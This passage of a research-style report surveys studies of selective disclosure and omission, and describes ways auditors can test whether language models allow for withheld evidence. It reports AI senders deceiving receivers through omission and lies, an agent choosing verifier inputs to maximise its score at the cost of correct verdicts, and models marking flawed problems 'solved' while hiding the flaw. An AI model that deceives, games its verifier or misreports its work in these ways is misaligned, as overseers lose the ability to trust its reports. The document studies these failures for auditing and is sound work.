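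Experience also helped. In a further version, Jin, Luca and Martin told participants after each round what the sender had withheld. Behavior gradually moved towards full disclosure, mainly because receivers learned to guess lower in this game after senders had profitably deceived them. But the receivers' stated beliefs about senders remained too trusting, so they still didn't understand what senders were doing.

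In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants the exact selection rule, so they didn't have to guess at anyone's motives. In each task, a computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed, and participants estimated their average. They first saw one of the six at random and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to reach three.

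For example, a participant sees 130 first, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must both be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70. The best estimate of the average of all six numbers is therefore (520 + 140) / 6 = 110.

Enke compared these participants with a control group who saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one. The two groups had equivalent information, but the first group's estimates were substantially biased towards the side they had guessed. Of the participants who followed a stable method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely.

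Every participant had to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting, so the mistake did not come from misunderstanding it. Enke's further experiments suggest that hidden numbers did not come to mind. Many participants averaged only the visible numbers even when the computer had hidden others at random and told them the average to expect. Neglect also increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, although working out a hidden number was just as easy. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers reduced neglect by about half.

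### What language models disclose and withhold

Mahmud and colleagues had language models play both roles in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 attributes of a case, such as details of an applicant's profile. It chose which ones to state, and could lie. The receiver could check a limited number of attributes, drawn from the half that were checkable, and then estimated all of them. The sender incurred a penalty for each attribute it stated and for each lie the receiver caught.

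The table shows what the senders omitted, weighted by how much each attribute mattered to the sender, and how receivers treated the omissions. The discount is zero if the receiver assumes each omitted attribute has its average value, and positive if the receiver assumes something worse.

| Model | Omitted as sender, 12 attributes | Omitted as sender, 24 attributes | Receiver's discount, 12 attributes |
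|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 50% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 54% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 77% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 60% | 0.03 |

With 24 attributes, the senders omitted at least half of what mattered to them, yet three of the receivers hardly reacted (the discounts were −0.01 for Kimi, 0.00 for Gemini and −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini). Their estimates of missing attributes were about what they would have been if nobody had chosen what to leave out. Full scepticism would not have been right either, because stating an attribute had a cost, which gave senders an innocent reason to omit it, and on some attributes the senders gained from an accurate estimate. The results therefore do not show how much the receivers should have adjusted their estimates when an attribute was missing.

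Mahmud and colleagues then changed how much the receiver could verify, using Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When nothing was verifiable and claims were free, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver learned the true value of every attribute Grok stated, Grok largely stopped inventing and began to omit unfavourable attributes, which verification did not cover. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate in this second version, so verification helped overall even though it shifted the deception to omission.

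Silence was also more common than lying in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated bargaining in supply chains. Each buyer was privately either a low or a high type, and another model classified what the buyer revealed in each message. Low types truthfully revealed their type at an average rate of 52.1% and high types at 48.2%. Low types pretended to be high at a rate of only 1.4%, and high types pretended to be low at a rate of 4.0%. In most of their other messages, buyers avoided the subject.

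Some models disclose information that hurts the side they represent. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, when negotiating a rental for a user, disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. A reader who assumed that the model would withhold everything unfavourable to the user would have been wrong.

### When the sender designs the evidence

In a different kind of game, Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a way of producing evidence and must then report the result. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out the theory in 2011. Suppose that 30 of 100 systems are sound and that a regulator approves any system at least 50% likely to be sound. With no further evidence, it approves none. The sender designs a test that all 30 sound systems and 30 of the 70 unsound ones pass. Half of the systems that pass are sound, so the regulator approves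 all 60.

The regulator knows how the test works and has every result, so it has made no mistake. The sender has hidden nothing, so unravelling would not help the regulator, which would need a better test.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) drew on this theory to measure how far language models could move another model's opinion on 475 debatable claims. The receiving model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its view on a seven-point scale. Its view moved an average of 0.23 points towards the sender's side after one message from DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive of seven senders, and 1.27 points after three rounds. The senders relied mostly on presenting evidence, appealing to credibility and describing consequences. Larger models varied their messages more from one round to the next.

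The size of the shift depended heavily on the receiver. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. If a receiver's initial beliefs are well calibrated and it allows for the sender's strategy, persuasion cannot raise its average belief, because the messages that raise its belief must balance those that lower it. Mistral's large average shift suggests that it largely failed to allow for the sender's strategy, although the claims may have been better supported than its initial beliefs implied. These are small models from 2024, so the sizes of the shifts may not carry over to current systems.

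Other experiments also found that models often depart from what game theory predicts:

- In *Information Bargaining* (2025), researchers checked five models in 62 persuasion settings that theorists had already analysed. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, gave answers close enough to the theory for the researchers to use them in further tests.
- *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had five models bargain over goods when one side lacked information that the other had. The information gap affected which side got the better deal, but in the opposite direction to the one game theory predicts. The effect was strongest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

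Models do better when they eventually see all the evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical London trials, in an order that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. The models' beliefs generally followed the strength of the evidence, and the order had only a limited effect. Larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with those calculated by Bayes' rule. Since no evidence stayed hidden, these results do not show that the models would allow for omissions.

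### An agent that chooses what its verifier sees

An AI system can also select the evidence that a program uses to judge the system's work. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) studies this in software that searches for the equation behind a physical process. A separate program, the verifier, checks a list of candidate equations against a numerical summary of simulated data. It identifies an equation, rejects the whole list, or returns no verdict. Some summaries sample the data so coarsely that the verifier rejects a list containing the correct equation.

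The researchers kept the data, the candidates and the verifier the same, and let three Claude models choose among twelve summaries. The models could see the verdict and score that each summary would produce. In 180 cases the correct equation was on the list, so rejecting the list was wrong. The table shows how many wrong verdicts resulted under each of four instructions.

| Model | Be accurate | Be decisive | Maximise the score | Report missing physics |
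|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 13 | 174 | 179 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 144 | 180 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 14 | 102 | 180 |

The scoring rule favored this choice. It gave 10 points for any definite verdict, plus up to 4 more for a rejection but at most 1 for an identification. A simple program that always took the highest-scoring summary rejected the correct equation in all 1,500 cases where that equation was on the list.

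The models could often recognise the bad summary. In separate prompts, Opus 4.8 named the summary with the coarsest sampling and most test functions as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. It chose that summary in 175 of those 188 cases when told to report missing physics, but in only 2 when told to be accurate. Because the researchers asked about trust separately, we cannot tell from the answers what the model took into account when choosing. The results still show that an auditor should find out what instructions the selecting model received, as well as whether it can tell good evidence from bad.

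Oikonomou and Raonic tried two safeguards. The first accepted a verdict only if four summaries based on the same time samples agreed. Across 1,800 cases, it produced 3 wrong verdicts and left 362 cases undecided. The second removed the choice of summary by always using the most detailed one available, which produced 41 wrong verdicts and left 317 cases undecided. On a second set of 900 simulated cases, the most detailed summary gave the right verdict every time, while the agreement rule made no errors but left 255 cases undecided.

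Agreement among the four summaries is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they share much of their data and can all be wrong together, as they were in the 3 remaining errors. The models also had to choose from a fixed set of summaries. An agent that could construct its own might find four that agreed on the wrong answer, but the experiment did not test this.

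## Whether language models notice omissions

Several of the receiving models in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment estimated missing attributes as if nobody had chosen what to leave out. To allow for an omission, a model has to detect that something is missing, lower its confidence by the right amount, and report the problem in its answer. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same firm conclusion, so the result does not show which step failed, and an auditor has to test each one separately.

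### Finding the missing lines

The easiest way to test whether a model can notice an omission is to give it a complete document and a copy with pieces removed. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) did this with poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. They removed about a tenth of the lines and asked 14 models to list the missing ones. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of listed lines that were missing, so a model gains little by copying out the whole document.

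The best average score was 71.2%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no model scored above 40% on the code. A simple program that compares the two texts would find every omission. The researchers also tested three of the models on the reverse task, finding lines from Harry Potter that had been inserted into the poems and code. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. On omissions, the same models scored between 30.2% and 73.5% on poems and between 29.0% and 35.7% on code. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a program, whereas the deleted lines were ordinary.

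Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism most of them use to relate one part of a text to another. At each position, the model compares a query with a key for each position it can draw on, and takes most of its information from the best matches. A deleted line has no position, so it has no key. To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader.

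Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single withheld item may be especially hard to spot. Letting Claude and Gemini reason at length before answering improved their scores by only 7.9% and added about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to an average input of 5,000. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

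Real omissions are rarely as simple as a deleted line. Some clinics use AI scribes, which draft a medical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. A second model, the judge, may then compare the note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges detect missing facts.

The researchers first needed notes they knew were complete. They could not rely on existing ones, because each of the 98 clinician-written notes they checked differed materially from its transcript. They therefore had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the note to match. From the repaired notes they made 500 pairs of a clean note and a copy with one error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained something added or altered in the other 202. The results below come from 495 of these pairs, built on 112 clean notes.

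The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. This measure overstates how well the judge would do in a clinic, where nobody has a clean copy to compare, so the researchers also recorded how often each judge flagged a note it saw on its own. The eight judges in the table used the same model but differed in whether they checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether the researchers asked once or combined eight answers.

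| Judge | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
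| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Asking a yes/no judge about completeness raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged to about 40%, but it then also flagged about a third of the complete ones. The judge was flagging more notes overall and was hardly any better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

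Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem either. One judge's original prompt stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes. The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its apparent gains disappeared when they tested the new prompts on consultations it had not used.

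#### Listing the facts and checking each one

What did help was to replace the question "is anything missing?" with many questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues built a sequence of steps to do this:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. A further check removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
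3. The judge decides whether each remaining fact is present in the note, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

A second version does the listing and checking in one prompt. GEPA had written that prompt during an early search, but the judge's settings kept the judge from following the instructions. The prompt became useful once the researchers let the judge reason at length.

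The step-by-step version flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes. The single prompt flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean notes, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Both did better when the missing fact was critical, with the step-by-step version catching 39.7% of those cases and the single prompt 58.9%. The step-by-step version also names the missing fact, whereas the single prompt returns only a low score.

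In further comparisons on 151 pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. Extra reasoning without a list brought the ordinary judge to 0.670, so more computation explains only part of the improvement.

The final decision also has to use the individual verdicts, because averaging them can hide an omission. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, since one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. When the researchers set a cutoff on that average that flagged 2.1% of clean notes, they caught 7.6% of the omissions. When they instead flagged every note that lacked a critical fact, they caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

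When the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a repetition elsewhere in the note, the step-by-step version caught none of 57 cases and the single prompt caught 4. The repetition usually sat under a different heading, where a hurried reader might miss it, though one could argue that such a note is not really incomplete. The step-by-step version's coverage score was also poor at detecting added or altered content, with a paired score of 0.661, because inventing a fact does not remove any of the others, so a user would need a separate check for accuracy.

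The false-alarm rates did not hold for notes from commercial scribes. The researchers tested 87 such notes in which a panel had confirmed an omission, and 174 in which it had confirmed no errors.

| Method | Benchmark notes with omissions flagged | Benchmark clean notes flagged | Commercial notes with omissions flagged | Commercial notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
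| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. Even so, a user would have to reset the threshold using their own notes. After the researchers did this, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the commercial notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others.

The study has other limits. The main results come from one family of GPT models, although a Gemini judge showed the same gap between omissions and other errors. No independent clinician has confirmed that a good note had to include the removed facts. A physician reviewed ten disputed notes and agreed with the step-by-step method over the best ordinary judge every time, but that physician is one of the study's authors. Fox and colleagues also use one of the tested judges in their production work.

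Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and false statements. That was a different task, and Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on the notes from their own study. If the finding holds more widely, humans miss many omissions, but about as often as they miss false statements.

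For a model reviewing a dossier, the main obstacle to this remedy is finding a source for the list of items to check. In the clinical study, the source was the transcript, which the judge could read in full. An evaluator who gives a model 10 of 20 test reports does not usually attach the other 10. If the model had a test plan naming all 20 tests, it could still look for a result for each one. Without a plan, it has to work out what a complete dossier would contain.

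### Lowering confidence when evidence is incomplete

A model that has lost some of its evidence should usually be less certain. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this on two OpenAI models with questions from SciQ (science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The models answered with no supporting text, with the full supporting text, and with about half of that text's sentences removed. The table gives the models' average stated confidence, followed by the percentage of answers that were correct.

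| Model and questions | No evidence | Half the evidence | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85% / 67% | 93% / 77% | 94% / 84% |
| GPT-3.5, general knowledge | 83% / 85% | 90% / 86% | 92% / 88% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 74% / 8% | 96% / 67% | 100% / 95% |
| GPT-4o, science | 93% / 73% | 95% / 82% | 99% / 92% |
| GPT-4o, general knowledge | 92% / 94% | 91% / 95% | 93% / 96% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 92% / 24% | 96% / 77% | 99% / 97% |

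Incomplete evidence raised confidence above the no-evidence level in five of the six cases. Some increase was justified, because half an explanation is still useful and accuracy rose too. But when half the full explanation was removed in the arithmetic problems, both models' confidence fell far too little to match their loss of accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points and its confidence by only 3, while GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 29 points and its confidence by 4.

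In this experiment the full text supported the correct answer, so shortening it weakened the evidence for that answer but did not make the evidence point to a wrong one, which selective omission can do. The two models are also much older than current systems, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

A reader can also be too confident because it miscounts the independent evidence. Naphade found that models often gave up their initial answer when every document opposed it, and also tried giving them several paraphrases of one opposing document. The paraphrases add no new evidence, so they should be less persuasive than different documents.

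| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With one or two documents, Llama changed its answer more often when the documents were different. As the number of documents grew, repetition became more effective. An evaluator could therefore make a dossier with little evidence more persuasive by including several summaries of the same favorable report. Asking the models to reason step by step after they had answered changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point.

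Evidence on the other side reduced the effect of repetition, at least for Llama. When the models began with one document for each answer, they needed more additional evidence before changing their answers. They detected conflicts between documents about 90% of the time and correctly identified which answer each document supported about 76% of the time. The second figure was especially low when nearly all the documents supported one answer, as they might in a dossier from a selective evaluator. Models were also more likely to keep their initial answer when a document supporting it came first.

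An auditor also could not rely on the model to identify which document had mattered most. Naphade asked Llama to name the document whose removal would change its answer the most, then checked by removing each one in turn. Llama was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing, since each question had about nine documents.

Models should be as cautious when evidence is weak as when it is missing. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 25 models the studies behind 100 expert medical reviews. The models answered 284 questions about whether a treatment raised, lowered or made no difference to some outcome. They could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

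One question was whether starting HIV treatment early increased the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in people who also had cryptococcosis, a fungal infection. One of two studies found a significantly higher risk and the other found no significant difference. A model answered that the risk was higher. The expert reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were very few cases, the diagnosis was partly subjective, and the people making it knew which treatment each patient had received.

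Polzak and colleagues found that the models were overconfident and that none was sceptical enough of low-quality findings. Reasoning models and larger models were not consistently better. For most questions, the researchers made sure that the supplied studies contained enough information to reach the experts' conclusion. The results therefore do not show how models would respond if an evaluator had withheld the strong studies.

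### Reporting the problem in the answer

A model can detect a flaw in a problem and still return a verdict that hides it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other was identical except for a value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The instructions required the models to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", but did not warn them that a problem might be flawed.

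One problem described a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. According to the other data, the left end of the beam rises by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version included a gauge reading that put it 2.84 mm lower. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but calculated an answer without the reading and marked the problem "solved". Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and based its answer on it.

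Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems they received. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as solved. Five of those corrections appeared only in the reply's prose, so software that read only the structured answer would have missed them.

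Older models failed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 5 often did the calculation that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. When Claude Opus 4.8 failed to reject a flawed problem, it usually did not mention the flaw. An auditor who saw only the status "solved" could not tell these failures from those of a model that had understood the problem.

Yang and Wang later replaced the answer "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the type of defect and explain it, without telling it to look for one.

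| Model | Flawed problems rejected, original form | Flawed problems rejected, new form | Valid problems solved, original form | Valid problems solved, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

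The new form made rejection much more common, but three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. Because the form asked about defects, it may have led models to look for defects as well as letting them report any they found. The figures also vary between runs. With an unchanged prompt, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same flawed problems in earlier runs but only 12 in the new run.

These problems contained contradictory or impossible information, which a model can find by reading and calculating, whereas a withheld test report leaves no contradiction. Eight of the 12 missed rejections also involved the same kind of beam problem, and AI raters, not engineers, decided whether a reply had mentioned the flaw. The results still suggest that adding an option such as "evidence incomplete" to a form for reviewing dossiers would help, provided the auditor also checks how often the model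 uses it for complete dossiers. If the only options are "approve" and "reject", a model that notices a gap can record it only in an explanation that may go unread.

### A three-arm test for selection neglect

An auditor can test a model for selection neglect by giving it the same dossier in three groups of trials. The auditor describes the items as a random draw in the first group, states that an interested party chose them in the second, and doesn't describe how they were chosen in the third. Everything else stays the same, so any systematic difference between the answers comes from the description.

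The auditor can compare the model's answers with the correct ones from the earlier example of five passes from a pool of 20 test reports. In every arm, the auditor shows the model the five passes and states the pool size, the even starting odds and the pass rates (0.9 for a sound system, 0.6 for an unsound one).

| Description of the five passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is sound |
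|---|---|---|
| The evaluator drew five of the 20 reports at random | 7.6 | 88% |
| The manufacturer shows five passes whenever it has that many | 1.0 | 50% |
| No description, if either rule is equally likely beforehand | 1.5 | 60% |

The description in the second arm has to include the manufacturer's rule for choosing reports. Without it, a sound reasoner would know that the manufacturer chose the reports but would have to guess how, and several answers could be defensible.

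The correct answer in the third arm depends on the model's prior over the rules, so the auditor can only check whether the model's answers are consistent. After showing the model the passes, the auditor asks it how likely it is that someone chose them deliberately. Suppose the model's answer is 75%, and these are the only two rules it gives any probability to. Its probability that the system is sound should then be 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 88%, or about 60%.

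A model that answers 88% in all three arms is neglecting selection. If it answers 88%, 50% and 88%, it can use a stated selection rule but otherwise treats the draw as random. The second pattern would be easier to fix, because the auditor could require the evaluator to describe how they compiled each dossier.

A model may also adjust only partially, which the auditor can measure by comparing the log odds in the first two arms. If a model gives odds of 7.6 to 1 after a random draw and 4 to 1 after deliberate selection, when full adjustment would give 1 to 1, it has made about a third of the necessary adjustment, since ln(7.6/4) / ln(7.6/1.0) ≈ 0.32.

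A model might lower its confidence merely because the word "manufacturer" sounds suspicious. Two additional dossiers can reveal this:

- All 20 reports are passes. Nothing is missing, so the model should be more than 99.9% sure that the system is sound, whoever supplied the reports.
- Five passes come from a rival who must show five reports and includes as many failures as possible. The rival would have shown a failure if there had been one, so all 20 tests must have passed. The probability is again above 99.9%.

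When the five passes come from the rival, a model that accounts for selection becomes more confident, while one that simply discounts evidence from interested parties becomes less confident.

The auditor should use invented products, so that the model cannot answer from its training, and run each trial in a new conversation, so that one description does not influence the next. Each arm needs many trials because answers can vary even when the input is the same. Recording the model's probability, its list of missing items and its final verdict separately is also useful, because a model may give the correct probability of 50% and still approve the system.

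Kim and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a comparison of the first two arms. For each of a set of science questions, they prepared evidence from a reputable source and evidence from an anonymous online post or an individual. Both versions contained the correct answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when the source was reputable, but they answered more accurately with the less credible one. A description of where evidence came from can therefore change a model's stated confidence without improving its answers. The experiment does not measure selection neglect, because a reputable source can still pick its evidence selectively and because the researchers wrote a different text for each source instead of keeping the dossier the same word for word, as a three-arm test does.

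## Testing a conclusion by removing and replacing inputs

The three-arm test keeps the dossier the same and changes the description of how someone chose it. An auditor can also change the dossier itself while asking the same question. Removing or replacing items shows which ones the conclusion depends on and how few would have to change to alter the model's answer. The auditor needs only the dossier and a way to rerun the model, not the evaluator's files.

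### Two baselines

An auditor should first ask the question without the dossier, to find out how the model answers from its training alone. Suppose a model approves a product in 95% of runs when given only the question, and in 97% when also given a dossier of ten reports. The reports have hardly affected the answer, so removing them one at a time will reveal little.

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) asked three models to label 250 published cancer trials as positive if they had met their main goal and negative if they had not, and removed the evidence in stages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last two rows, Windisch reversed the outcome in the text and counted an answer as correct if it matched the reversed text.

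| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| Article's identifier (DOI) only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract, outcome reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same, with the original identifier | 99% | 97% | 95% |

A program that always answered "positive" would be right for 58% of these trials, so the identifier alone helped only a little. The models did better with titles, but some titles state the result, so the second row does not measure only what the models learned in training.

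The other baseline is noise, which the auditor measures by giving the model the unchanged dossier many times and recording how often the answer varies. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of language models that write code to analyse data, found that results differed between runs with identical settings. It recommends doing many runs and using models from at least two providers, although it tested only one task on one dataset.

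Suppose the model approves the product in half of its runs. With 20 runs, the standard error of that rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 16 points, so if removing a report moves the approval rate from 50% to 70%, the report may still have had no effect. Four times as many runs would halve the error. Even a model that approves in all 20 runs might not approve next time, since a true approval rate of 86% would produce 20 approvals out of 20 about 5% of the time.

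The auditor should also repeat the runs with the items in random orders. If the answers vary more than they do with a fixed order, the model is sensitive to order, as Naphade's models were. Deleting an item moves the ones below it up the list, so an auditor who ignored this sensitivity could mistake the effect of the move for the effect of the deletion.

### Leaving items out

In the simplest deletion test, the auditor removes one item, runs the model again, and puts the item back before removing the next. The auditor also has to remove every mention of the item from the rest of the dossier, such as a line in a summary table. Otherwise the model may still have the information.

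A dossier of ten items allows 10 single deletions and 45 deletions of pairs. Running each of these 55 altered dossiers 20 times takes 1,100 runs. Removing every set of three would add 120 dossiers, and a dossier of 100 items has 4,950 pairs. Testing so many changes also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 3 of the 55 deletions would look influential by chance alone. The auditor should retest the deletions with the largest effects, using new runs, before relying on them.

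Removing inputs in pairs is worth the extra runs because single deletions can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a model rejects a product because of a brake failure described in both a test report and a customer's letter. If the auditor removes only one, the model still has the other, so neither seems to matter, although the answer would change if both were gone. Removing pairs will miss the evidence too if a third document describes the same failure. An auditor can reduce this problem by grouping items that describe the same event or come from the same source, and deleting each group as a whole.

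Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, found that redundancy also affects which evidence a model quotes. They asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to quote the passages supporting their answers, then compared the quotations with passages that human annotators had marked. When a model left out a marked passage, it was usually because the document contained redundant evidence. The quotations can therefore omit evidence that would have been enough to support the answer.

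Elbakian and Carton also tested the models with only the marked passages. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, both models answered about 89% correctly with the whole text and about 66% without the marked passages. With only the marked passages, they scored 83% and 80%. Keeping one item and removing the rest is a useful addition to a deletion test, and it requires only ten more dossiers for ten items. In the brake example, the model would reject the product when given only the report and also when given only the letter, which would reveal the redundancy.

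#### The smallest set that reverses the answer

The *tipping point* of a conclusion is the smallest change in the evidence, seen or unseen, that reverses it. In a deletion test, it is the smallest set of items whose removal changes the model's answer.

In the running example, the dossier contains nine passes and one failure, and the question is whether at least 80% of all 20 tests passed. Suppose the model assumes that the pool has the same pass rate as the dossier. If the auditor removes five passes, four of the remaining five reports are passes, exactly 80%, so the answer is still yes. Removing a sixth pass leaves three passes and one failure, or 75%, which changes the answer to no, so the smallest reversing set has six reports.

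The test reports in this example are interchangeable, but real documents usually aren't, so an auditor who tried every set of up to five would have to test 637 altered dossiers. A quicker method is to remove the most influential item, test the remaining nine, remove the most influential of those, and continue. Removing six items this way takes only 45 altered dossiers. The number of items removed when the conclusion reverses is an upper limit on how many must be removed, because a smaller set may also reverse it. The method can overlook a redundant pair, since neither item looks influential until the other is removed.

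### Replacing items and hiding names

An auditor can also replace an item with its opposite, which has a stronger effect than deleting it. In the running example, turning one pass into a failure leaves eight passes out of ten, and the answer is still yes. Turning a second pass into a failure lowers the rate to 70% and changes the answer to no, which would take six deletions.

Replacement also tests whether the model uses the evidence at all. If every report in a dossier is a pass, a model that ignores the reports and one that relies on them may both approve the product after every deletion. If the auditor replaces the passes with failures, only the model that relies on the reports should change its answer.

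The replacement has to be consistent with the rest of the input. Windisch reversed the outcomes in all 250 abstracts by changing their results and conclusions, and also had to edit 13 titles and 4 descriptions of methods to keep the text coherent. The models' answers matched the reversed outcomes in 96% to 99% of cases, so their high scores on the original abstracts did not come mainly from memorized trial results.

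If a replacement does not change the answer, the auditor still has to find out why. The model may have ignored the item, or it may have processed the item but discounted it. Sun and colleagues found that models are less swayed by a passage when it contradicts their training in an implausible way, so a modest, believable reversal is a better test than a dramatic one.

The auditor can also test whether names influence the answer by replacing product, company and author names with neutral labels such as "Product A", removing identifiers, and comparing the answers. A difference suggests that the model relied on what it already associated with the names. Windisch did the opposite, adding the original identifier to abstracts whose outcomes had been reversed. Accuracy did not change for GPT-5.2 and fell by one percentage point, or two to three trials out of 250, for each of the other two models.

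Hiding names can change a model's answer by removing relevant evidence, so a change is not always a sign of bias. A drug's name may lead the model to use trials from its training data that the evaluator left out. The auditor should check what the model drew from its training data before deciding which answer is better.

### Finding influential data without trying every subset

Trying every subset soon becomes impossible when a dossier is a large dataset. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, give the example of removing 4 observations from 400. There are more than a billion ways to do it, and at one second each the work would take over 33 years. They propose an approximation for regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others, and for many other standard statistical methods:

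1. Give every observation a weight of 1 and calculate the result.
2. For each observation n, calculate its influence score ψₙ, the rate at which the result changes as the weight of that observation changes. Removing the observation, which takes its weight from 1 to 0, changes the result by about −ψₙ.
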